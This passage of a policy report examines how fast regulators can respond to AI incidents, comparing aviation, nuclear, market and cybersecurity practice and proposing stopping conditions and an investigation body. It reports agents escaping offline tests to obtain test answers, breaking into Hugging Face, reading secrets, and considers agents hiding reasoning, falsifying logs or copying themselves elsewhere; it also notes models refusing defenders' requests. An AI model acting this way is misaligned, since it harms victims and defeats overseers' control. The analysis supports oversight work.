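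When customers misuse a hosted model, the developer can suspend their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. These measures still work if taken a month later, because the model runs only on computers that the developer or its cloud company controls. A regulator's order can't recover stolen data or delete attack software the model has already written. It also becomes less useful as other models catch up. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months.

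For an internal model, the July dates show roughly what an order to stop the agents could have prevented after different delays, if an authority had somehow known the source. An order after a day would have protected Hugging Face's private source code. An order after a week might still have prevented the break-in at OpenAI. After a month, an order could only have changed how OpenAI ran its next tests.

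All of that assumes the agents stay on the developer's computers. Colgan and colleagues warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

#### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody can download them, run the model without supervision, and train it further to remove its safeguards. If testers then discover a dangerous capability, websites can take down the files, but this doesn't affect existing copies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, adds that early signs of trouble are harder to detect in such models because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

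Authorities could still tell cloud companies not to run the model. This would stop many ordinary users, since large models need expensive hardware. Determined attackers could run it elsewhere, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the facilities able to run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those able to train one.

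A ban would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's investigators used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to study the July intrusion after commercial models refused their requests. If authorities had banned GLM-5.2, the company would have had to work without it, while a criminal with a copy could have ignored the ban.

The best time to act is before the weights are released, and some developers give regulators time to do so by offering a hosted version first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, and the joint British and American assessment appeared four days before the planned release of the weights. Four days would have been enough for an authority with power over Moonshot, in practice a Chinese one, to issue an emergency order. Regulators don't have this time when a developer publishes the weights on the first day.

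After a model is released, it makes more sense to warn likely targets. If testers find that the model can exploit a software flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the fix works against every copy of the model. Warnings help much less with biological weapons, because protecting people against a pathogen takes much longer than fixing software.

### How ready governments are

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues assessed preparations for a loss of control over AI and found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising one and no clear threshold for treating it as an emergency. They also warned that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Ten months later, Gruetzemacher (2026) wrote that very little research deals with what to do after a system begins operating outside human control.

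Thresholds matter because officials rarely start an emergency response over a vague worry. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tried them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for international escalation, two led to a lower-level alert and three were dismissed. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for near misses and for harm that builds up from many small events.

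One of Gomez and colleagues' criteria requires immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report a single case of smallpox. They would escalate before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Most triggers in EU and Californian law apply only after harm has occurred.

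The July intrusion would probably have met the loss-of-control criterion as soon as OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, but reaching that understanding took longer than any other step. Gomez and colleagues also tested their own criteria on cases they had chosen, so the results don't show how quickly officials would reach the same decision with incomplete information.

Some governments would lack the power to intervene even if they decided to. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that UK ministers would lack the legal powers they need to step in during an AI crisis (Gevao, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). It recommended emergency powers to get information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models.

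China has done more formal planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines add four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues consider the preparations for a catastrophe underdeveloped, because existing rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems.

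In Australia, officials might fall back on their plans for cyberattacks. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that these plans are a poor fit and that a separate AI plan should bring AI companies and data centre operators into the response. That seems sensible, because these companies hold most of the controls.

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers the broadest comparison, assessing 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August. Most countries did fairly well on institutions, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for controlling how models are deployed. There were also clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises.

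Public documents are a rough guide to readiness, because a government may have a good secret plan or a published one that nobody has practised. Exercises can reveal more. RAND runs some in which participants play senior US national security officials who have to recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis.

### Private containment and late inquiries

All this may overstate the need for fast public action. Companies and other private organisations have ended most known AI incidents themselves, with limited damage. Hugging Face removed the intruders without help from a regulator, and the attacks by the AI Security Institute's test agents failed. A slow inquiry can also prevent the next incident. OpenAI's review after the July intrusion uncovered the Medicare breach, and the company has since tightened its rules for responding to alerts.

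This reply fits the events of 2026 fairly well, but "contained" overstates what happened in some of them. The July attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out, and nobody contained the Medicare breach. There may also be incidents that no one has noticed. Larger collections of cases don't settle the matter either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,705 media-reported entries on AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them, but its data record what people reportedly did, not whether it reduced the harm.

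It also helped that the agents in July were trying to get test answers, not to destroy anything. An agent working for a criminal could have done much more harm with the same access. Many of the agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which gave investigators a record to read. If future agents hide their reasoning or falsify more of their logs, companies will take longer to notice an incident, and a late inquiry will have less evidence to examine.

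The reply would be even weaker if agents could keep running after their developer ended the run, for instance by copying themselves to rented servers. The developer could not then stop them alone, and someone would have to coordinate many companies at once, probably across borders.

Open-weight models could create the same problem without any agent escaping. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download one with similar hacking ability by about the end of January 2027. The people running it may keep no logs, and no developer will be able to switch it off. An inquiry may still identify the attackers, but changing how one company runs its tests won't prevent the next attack.

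## Staff, expertise and tools for investigation

A regulator with the right to demand a company's logs may still not read them for months because its investigators are busy with other cases. The wait depends on how many investigators it has, how fast they work and how many cases arrive.

### How many investigators there are

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the whole office has more than 140 people and its AI safety unit has over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36. This is probably the AI safety unit, counted at a different time or in a slightly different way.

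The best figure for the safety unit, whose staff would investigate a frontier model, is about 40 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times article from late September that still gives this number. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, which would have brought the unit to nearly 80 if they had all joined it. They may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the July report may have described the existing unit as new.

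The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. That is about four times the number who do this work now, since the figure of 140 includes staff with other duties. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, but the annual report of DSIT, then its parent department, puts the technical staff alone at over 100. AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total must be higher.

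The £360 million that the British government has committed to the institute is a total, not an annual budget. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put that budget at about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the ratio as "almost six times". It counts $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a two-year government loan, so the two ratios roughly agree. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

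Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. The White House removed one CAISI director in April after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The following day, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By November CAISI still had no permanent head. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists six teams, none of which was hiring.

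A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But more money might not have changed the June export order on Anthropic's models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, but its results had little influence on the decision.

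Other British regulators are also short of money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament that this amounts to a 35% cut, and she called resources the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. According to Computer Weekly, the regulators at the hearing said they mostly had the legal powers they needed against AI discrimination but lacked the capacity to use them.

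### How a full workload becomes a delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a team can fall months behind even when it works faster than cases arrive. In the standard single-server model, one team handles cases one at a time, in order. Cases arrive at random, on average λ a month, and the team can finish μ a month on average, though some cases take much longer than others. The team is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. A new case finds on average ρ/(1 − ρ) cases ahead of it, including the one in progress, and each takes 1/μ months:

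average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1/μ

Suppose the team can finish two cases a month.

| Cases arriving per month | Share of time the team is busy | Average cases ahead of a new one | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | Half a month |
| 1.5 | 75% | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 1.8 | 90% | 9 | 4.5 months |
| 1.9 | 95% | 19 | 9.5 months |
| 2 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

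Between the first row and the third, the number of cases rises by 80% and the wait becomes nine times as long. The team in the third row still has a tenth of its time free, but it can't use a quiet week in March to work on three cases that arrive together in April.

Small changes in staff can therefore greatly change how long cases wait for a busy team. If the team with 1.8 cases a month loses 5% of its capacity, the wait more than doubles, to about 9.5 months. If it gains 20%, the wait falls to about five and a half weeks.

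Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving that year. Spread evenly, that is about two a month, enough to overwhelm the hypothetical team even without cases from other developers. If all 19 had arrived on the same day, the team would have started on the last one nine months later.

AISI has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT, or about one a month since its founding in November 2023. This gives a rough idea of what a real team can do, but those were mostly planned tests, and investigating an incident may take more or less work.

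CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also checks the encryption in products that the US and Canadian governments buy, and it has a backlog. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the last 30 checks took an average of 348 days. NIST has lost more than 700 posts since the start of 2025. It had still reduced the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but the official in charge said the queue would be much better without the recent losses.

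#### Where the model is too simple

Real regulators don't take every case in order. Suppose one case in nine is urgent, and the team takes it next after finishing its current case. With 1.8 cases arriving a month, urgent cases wait about half a month and the others about five months. The average wait is still 4.5 months. If the team drops its current work for an urgent case, it can start almost at once. Both approaches depend on somebody recognising the urgent case when it arrives, and the early signs at OpenAI in May and June did not look urgent to the people who saw them.

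The model also leaves out some ways to save time. A team can work on a second case while it waits for a company's reply to the first, and it can treat several related incidents as one. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases probably did not need a full investigation. But incidents tend to come in clusters, which make waits longer than the model predicts. One company's review can turn up several incidents at once, or a new AI model can misbehave in many places.

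It isn't clear how much of the AI Office's delay since August comes from a shortage of staff. The office had written to more than 30 companies, and about 40 people is not many to read the replies and also investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. But the dispute over whether the AI Act covers testing could also explain the delay, and more investigators would not settle that dispute.

### Pay, nationality and clearance

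Governments and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. At AISI, staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, The Star reports. Some call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress that CAISI needs money to recruit skilled people. People on short tours bring recent knowledge of how the companies work, but an investigator who stays for a year may leave in the middle of a case.

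Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates further. CAISI hires only US citizens and requires them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that tries to break models' safeguards, is American, so a similar rule in Britain would have excluded him. Investigators who need to see secret intelligence also need security clearance, and the checks can take months. So a regulator can't do much hiring after an incident has started.

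Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would investigate or own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for $900 billion, so selling shares to avoid a conflict of interest can be very expensive. Past employment can also cause political trouble. Collin Burns, the CAISI director who lasted four days, had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because the administration disliked the company.

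Reorganisations cause delays even when nobody leaves. After the new British government broke up DSIT in July, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that an organisation like its replacement would need 12 months to get going. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying this is equivalent to three generations of frontier models.

### Outside evaluators

A regulator can hire outside evaluators when its own staff are busy, but it may not find many. Christoph says the pool of independent experts qualified to test frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own unit. After one large incident, several regulators could easily want the same few people. A contract signed in advance that guarantees a number of days of work would help more than a list of experts.

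Good evaluators often depend on developers for access, computing credits or future invitations, as METR and Redwood Research did when they studied the Hugging Face intrusion. Evaluators would have less reason to worry about a developer's goodwill if a regulator paid them and used its own powers to obtain the evidence. The EU checks experts' recent contracts for financial ties, but this is less likely to identify an expert who hopes to work for the developer later.

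Two American proposals would increase the supply of expertise. A draft bill would have CAISI license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that reports problems may lose customers, so CAISI would have to check the auditors' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre. It could recruit from the same pool as industry while remaining independent of commercial interests, and its staff could work on the same kind of problem for years.

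Staff and contractors can't test a model without access to it. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models before August, including Anthropic's Mythos. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AISI has far more testers than the AI Office but no power to require access.

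### What AI tools can speed up

AI can do some of the reading an investigation requires. Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real warnings from the noise in its daily security data. After the July intrusion, its investigators had AI agents build a timeline from the attackers' recorded actions, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. A regulator could use similar tools to analyze a company's logs and internal messages and compare the company's answers with them.

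AI can also help with tests. AISI's testers use a program that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts until its safeguards fail. AI agents could rerun a claimed attack on a copy of a network, or flag runs in which a model may have cheated for people to check first.

These tools shorten only part of the response time. In the invented hospital supplier case, testing took 20 of the 47 days. Cutting it to five days would reduce the total to 32, and even instant testing would leave 27 days for noticing, reporting, obtaining the logs, deciding and carrying out the order. AI can draft a request for information in a minute, but the company still has the same amount of time to answer and to exercise its right to be heard. Officials also have to judge whether the evidence justifies an order and explain their reasoning to a court.

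The tools could do more for the cases still waiting. If the team that receives 1.8 cases a month could use them to finish three a month instead of two, the average wait would fall from 4.5 months to half a month.

AI may also increase the number of arrivals. *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, cites anecdotal evidence from regulators that chatbots have made it much easier to file formal complaints, some of them packed with irrelevant legal material. Someone has to sift even the worst ones. If arrivals also rose by half, to 2.7 a month, the wait would be three months, which would erase most of the improvement. The firm suggests automated sorting, higher thresholds for opening a case and word limits on first submissions. Word limits seem the safest of these, since a higher threshold could exclude a vague but correct warning.

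Investigators also need money for computing power. In July, AISI warned that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The outside study of the July intrusion relied on roughly $400,000 in computing credits, equal to 4% of CAISI's regular annual budget.

### Using a suspect's model to investigate it

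The best tools usually come from the companies a regulator may have to investigate. If a model tends to adopt the point of view of the agents it is reading about, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the outside study, the regulator may have to redo some of the analysis.

Using a developer's hosted model can also reveal to the developer what investigators suspect, because their questions and evidence pass through its servers. A contract could forbid the developer to read them, but the regulator would have trouble checking that it had complied. The model may also be unavailable when the regulator needs it. The models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data, and any foreign regulator using Fable 5 in June would have lost access for 18 days because of the US export order.

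Free access also creates a conflict of interest. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. This may be a reasonable arrangement for the lab, which will work on biological threats and is separate from AISI, but it would be a bad one for a body that had to decide whether to fine either company.

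Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident. This suits regulators too, because the evidence stays in-house and no company can switch the model off. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but this matters less for sorting logs than for testing how well a frontier model can attack a network. Investigators would still need to read a random sample of the records themselves. They could also give the same records to models from two unrelated developers and start with those on which the models disagree, although both models may miss the same thing.

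## Faster investigation: practice in other sectors and proposals for AI

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and computer networks also have small teams of investigators and face hazards that can develop faster than those teams can investigate. They have had decades longer than AI regulators to work out which tasks need a person and which can be settled in advance.

### Aviation

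On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The airline took its other MAX 9s out of service that night, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 MAX 9s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, published a preliminary report on 6 February. It determined the probable cause in June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident.

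The NTSB can compel evidence and testimony, but it can't ground an aircraft. After it hears of a major accident, it quickly decides how large a response to make and sends a "go-team" of specialists suited to the case (NTSB, 2024). Working groups stay at the scene for a few days to several weeks (NTSB, 2024), but they don't determine the cause while they are there. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident* says a preliminary factual report is typically ready within two weeks and the final report after about 18 to 24 months.

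The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the investigating country must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within 12 months if possible.

The early report of plain facts would be easy to adopt for AI. After OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, outsiders waited 36 days for a detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion. A report within two weeks listing which systems the agents had reached and which models they ran on would have been useful to other companies, even if it didn't explain why the intrusion happened.

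The NTSB also lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions join an investigation as "parties", but they may send only people with technical expertise, who report to the NTSB. When METR and Redwood Research studied the July intrusion, OpenAI set the period and chose the first transcripts. Under a party system, OpenAI's engineers would have reported to the investigators and worked alongside engineers from Hugging Face.

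Annex 13 investigations aim only at prevention and do not apportion blame or liability (Uniting Aviation, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*). Courts and regulators can still punish an airline, but only in separate proceedings, and US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. This separation would be harder to arrange for AI now that the lawsuits have begun, because an engineer who expects to be a witness has good reason to say little to anyone. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law over the July intrusion.

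Annex 13 also settles which country investigates. *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, IFALPA's guide for pilots, says that if a crash occurs in a country outside the convention that doesn't intend to investigate, the job passes to the country where the aircraft is registered, or failing that to the country of its operator, designer or manufacturer. Countries have no similar agreement on who investigates when an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian government portal.

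Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. People notice a crash at once, whereas OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach. Aircraft also carry flight recorders, which the airline can't easily edit. But the cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska flight held only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant for decades, so it doesn't have to send a team to find out what is happening there. The operator has to give the inspectors the same immediate access that its regular employees have. It also has to notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of certain less serious events.

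Automatic systems, rather than any of these people, stop a runaway reactor. If the temperature, pressure or power goes outside its limits, the systems push the control rods in and end the chain reaction within seconds. For slower problems, the plant's licence conditions set time limits. If a backup pump fails, for example, the operator may have three days to repair it before it has to shut the reactor down. The operator and the NRC agree on this limit in advance, so they don't have to argue at the deadline about whether the danger justifies the lost revenue.

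OpenAI's responders had no such rule on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a test run and let the run continue. A resident inspector might have heard about that decision the same day, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. But the inspector might not have objected, since the responders were competent people looking at the same alert.

Inspectors can miss serious problems even when they are stationed at a plant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years with NRC inspectors on site. The NRC also worries that inspectors may grow too close to the people they see every day, so it limits their time at one plant, traditionally to seven years.

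It is also much easier to write limits for a reactor than for an AI model. Engineers know which temperatures are dangerous, and the plant will be much the same in ten years. An AI model has no equivalent gauge, and its developer may replace it twice in a year.

### Securities markets

On 6 May 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and US shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues recall. No official could have understood this "Flash Crash" in time to stop it. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed, and most shares had recovered by about 3 p.m.

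The staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. By then the SEC had already approved a trial rule, on 10 June, that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Prosecutors did not charge a London trader with contributing to the crash until April 2015.

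The market already had automatic halts in 2010, but they weren't triggered. Regulators had introduced them after the crash of 1987, and by 2010 the first threshold was a fall of 10%, which the market as a whole didn't quite reach. Regulators later lowered that threshold. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

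Automatic rules cause false alarms too. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual shares and funds 1,278 times, and some halts made it harder for traders to value the funds. But each halt lasted only minutes, so the exchanges could tolerate many mistakes.

Trading halts work well because an exchange can watch one simple number continuously, stop every trade in the affected share, and restart trading easily. A developer has comparable control over tests of its own agents, but less over a model that millions of people use for different things. Nobody has such control over an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

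### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the closest comparison to AI and the least reassuring. In March 2022, Congress passed a law giving operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can subpoena companies that don't answer its questions. But the reporting requirements begin only with the agency's final rule, which it postponed from October 2025 to May 2026. Even on that schedule, the rule would come more than four years after the law.

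The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to copy the NTSB. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it brought together government officials and industry experts. Its best-known review examined how hackers linked to China got into Microsoft's email service and read American officials' messages. The board published its findings in April 2024, less than eight months after announcing the review. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

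The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. It was also created by executive order. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks, and the board had not returned by late July 2026. The NTSB, which exists under an act of Congress, has lasted since 1967. An AI investigation body without a statute could easily be shut down during a major investigation.

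### What acts first, and who explains it later

| Sector | What acts first | How quickly | Who finds the cause | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Cockpit warnings; later, the airline or regulator grounds the type | Seconds; then hours to days | NTSB or its foreign counterpart | Usually 12–24 months |
| Nuclear power | Automatic shutdown systems | Seconds | NRC | Weeks to months |
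| Securities markets | Automatic trading halts | Seconds or less | SEC and CFTC | 147 days for the Flash Crash |
| Cybersecurity | The victim's own monitoring and staff | Minutes to days, if they notice | Review board, until January 2025 | Under 8 months for the Microsoft case |

In all four sectors, an event that lasts minutes is over before an investigator can act. Machines or people already at the controls have to respond, using rules written beforehand. Investigators later find out why the event happened, and their findings improve the rules.

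A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows how an investigation after an accident can lead to a rule that works within seconds in later emergencies. Both aircraft had a device that tells crews on converging paths whether to climb or descend. One crew followed its device and descended. The other crew's device told them to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller told them to. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow the device even if a controller disagrees.

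A slow investigation of an AI incident can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to a better automatic response. A fine alone would leave the systems that the next agent encounters largely unchanged.

### Stopping conditions for agents

A developer and a regulator could agree in advance on events that automatically pause a test. For example, a test that is supposed to run offline could stop if an agent connects to the internet or gains administrator rights that nobody gave it. The test would resume only after someone had explained what happened. This would shorten the deciding and stopping parts of the response-time sum, and the reporting part too if the system notified the regulator of each pause.

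The first of these conditions would have stopped OpenAI's tests when agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July 2026, more than three days before they broke into Hugging Face. This is partly hindsight, because the conditions were chosen to fit a known case. The pause would also have to run on equipment that the agents couldn't reach, since they took control of several of OpenAI's internal systems.

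A false alarm costs little here. Suppose wrongly pausing a test costs $50,000 in lost time (F) and missing a real escape costs $5 million (M). By the rule p > F / (F + M), a pause makes sense whenever the chance of a real escape (p) is above about 1%. That would justify an automatic pause even if the great majority of alarms were false. Withdrawing a public model costs far more, so it makes sense to leave that decision to people.

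July's bipartisan House bill would require a kill switch that can slow down or suspend a model as well as shut it down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). However, the switch would help little until someone decides when to use it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention legal experts who want "circuit breakers" for systems of several interacting agents.

Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in how often harmful events occur, as banks do with fraud losses. A bank expects some fraud every day and escalates when losses pass a preset tolerance. A developer could similarly expect a few agents to try forbidden shortcuts and pause its tests if the number tripled overnight. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, and banks reached such agreement only after they had standard categories.

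The 2010 Flash Crash shows the risk of fixing the conditions for a pause too early. The 10% market fall needed to halt trading had been set in 1998 and was not reached during the crash. AI agents could learn to avoid the conditions that trigger a pause, or future models could cause harm in ways nobody is measuring. It would help if the law required only that such conditions exist, and guidance that officials review every few months specified what they are.

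### Permanent access and inspectors on site

Standing access to logs would mainly shorten the time it takes to obtain evidence. In the invented hospital supplier case, the regulator spent 14 of its 47 days waiting for logs. The European Commission may already be able to arrange standing access through its power to specify near-real-time access. An inspector at the company could also shorten the reporting delay by hearing about an incident from the people handling it.

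Stationing inspectors at AI developers would not have to be very expensive. Two inspectors at each of five developers would cost £1.45 million a year in salaries, if each earned the £145,000 that the UK's AI Security Institute pays its best-paid staff below the most senior level. Colleagues to analyse their findings would add to the cost. But the inspectors would already be at the company when an incident began, so the case would not have to wait for a busy central team to become free.

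The security risk is harder to deal with. If an inspector can read a developer's logs or run its models, so can anyone who steals the inspector's password. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored secrets in July, and a similar incident could expose an inspector's credentials. Giving inspectors a separate, read-only copy of the logs would limit the damage. Access to model weights is more dangerous, and an inspector will seldom need it until there is a specific claim to test.

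Companies also worry about their trade secrets. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers restrict outside auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on site. That would protect secrets but could badly slow an investigation. The outside researchers in July needed AI agents to get through the transcripts, and auditors who can't take records away would have to run such tools on the company's premises.

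Davis-Besse suggests that access alone won't be enough. An inspector at an AI company can't watch tens of thousands of agents, and would depend on the same monitoring tools as the company. Moving inspectors between developers every two years or so would make it harder for them to grow close to any one developer. Each inspector would also have seen how a competitor works, which would help them spot bad practice but will worry the competitors.

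### A standing investigation body

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in September for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their proposal at length. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. They write that no US agency currently has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts, and the only people who examined the July incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

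Such a body would obtain evidence and test claims faster, though it would not have noticed the intrusion any sooner. Its staff would already have their powers and contracts in place, so they wouldn't spend nine days agreeing on terms, as OpenAI and the outside researchers did.

To meet companies' objections, Arnold and Llerena would open investigations only after clear triggers, limit them to the incident, protect some confidential information by law and give one agency priority. Giving one agency priority matters to a company's engineers, who may otherwise have to answer overlapping requests. By October, OpenAI faced questions from the FTC, the European Commission and a Senate subcommittee, as well as a lawsuit, and the same logs probably contained much of the information sought.

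However, an investigation confined to the incident could miss earlier warnings. The period that OpenAI set for the outside study left out the warnings in May. Arnold and Llerena themselves say an investigation should ask about earlier signs of trouble, so the investigating body would need the right to look back as far as it thought necessary.

The triggers could be numbers that a company can check on the first day. Gomez and colleagues describe EU rules for financial firms whose computer systems fail. The criteria include whether the failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two or more member states. Firms also have to add up related incidents with the same cause. Under a similar rule, several small escapes from one series of tests could together trigger an investigation, even if none would alone.

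#### Preserving evidence

Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident, and Arnold and Llerena want a similar duty for AI. This would give investigators evidence sooner and sometimes prevent it from being lost. After an agent incident, the equivalent evidence includes the logs, the prompts, the software tools and a frozen copy of the model. The outside researchers in July had no such copy of OpenAI's research model to run, so they had to infer its behaviour from transcripts.

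A preservation duty should not stop a company from switching off a dangerous model, and it doesn't have to, because the company can stop every running copy and keep the weights offline. Storing one model's weights costs little, though the company would have to guard them. The logs of thousands of agents take up more space, so the law would have to set how long companies must keep them when no incident is yet known. The Medicare breach came to light up to 55 days afterwards, so 30 days looks too short.

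A coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration for a single independent investigation of the July incident with outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. A one-time investigation is quicker to set up and can start without a new law, but its organizers have to find staff, agree on access and settle its legal powers while the evidence gets older.

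### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines several of these ideas. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set developers' duties according to their size. Obernolte's office says basing duties on size would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

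#### Reports and outside verifiers

The bill would shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer reasonably believes a critical safety incident has happened. More importantly, it counts loss of control of a model as such an incident even if nobody has been hurt, which the state laws don't. OpenAI's discovery of a compromised internal service on 5 July would arguably have qualified. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company's lawyers could still argue that a model breaking out of one test doesn't count.

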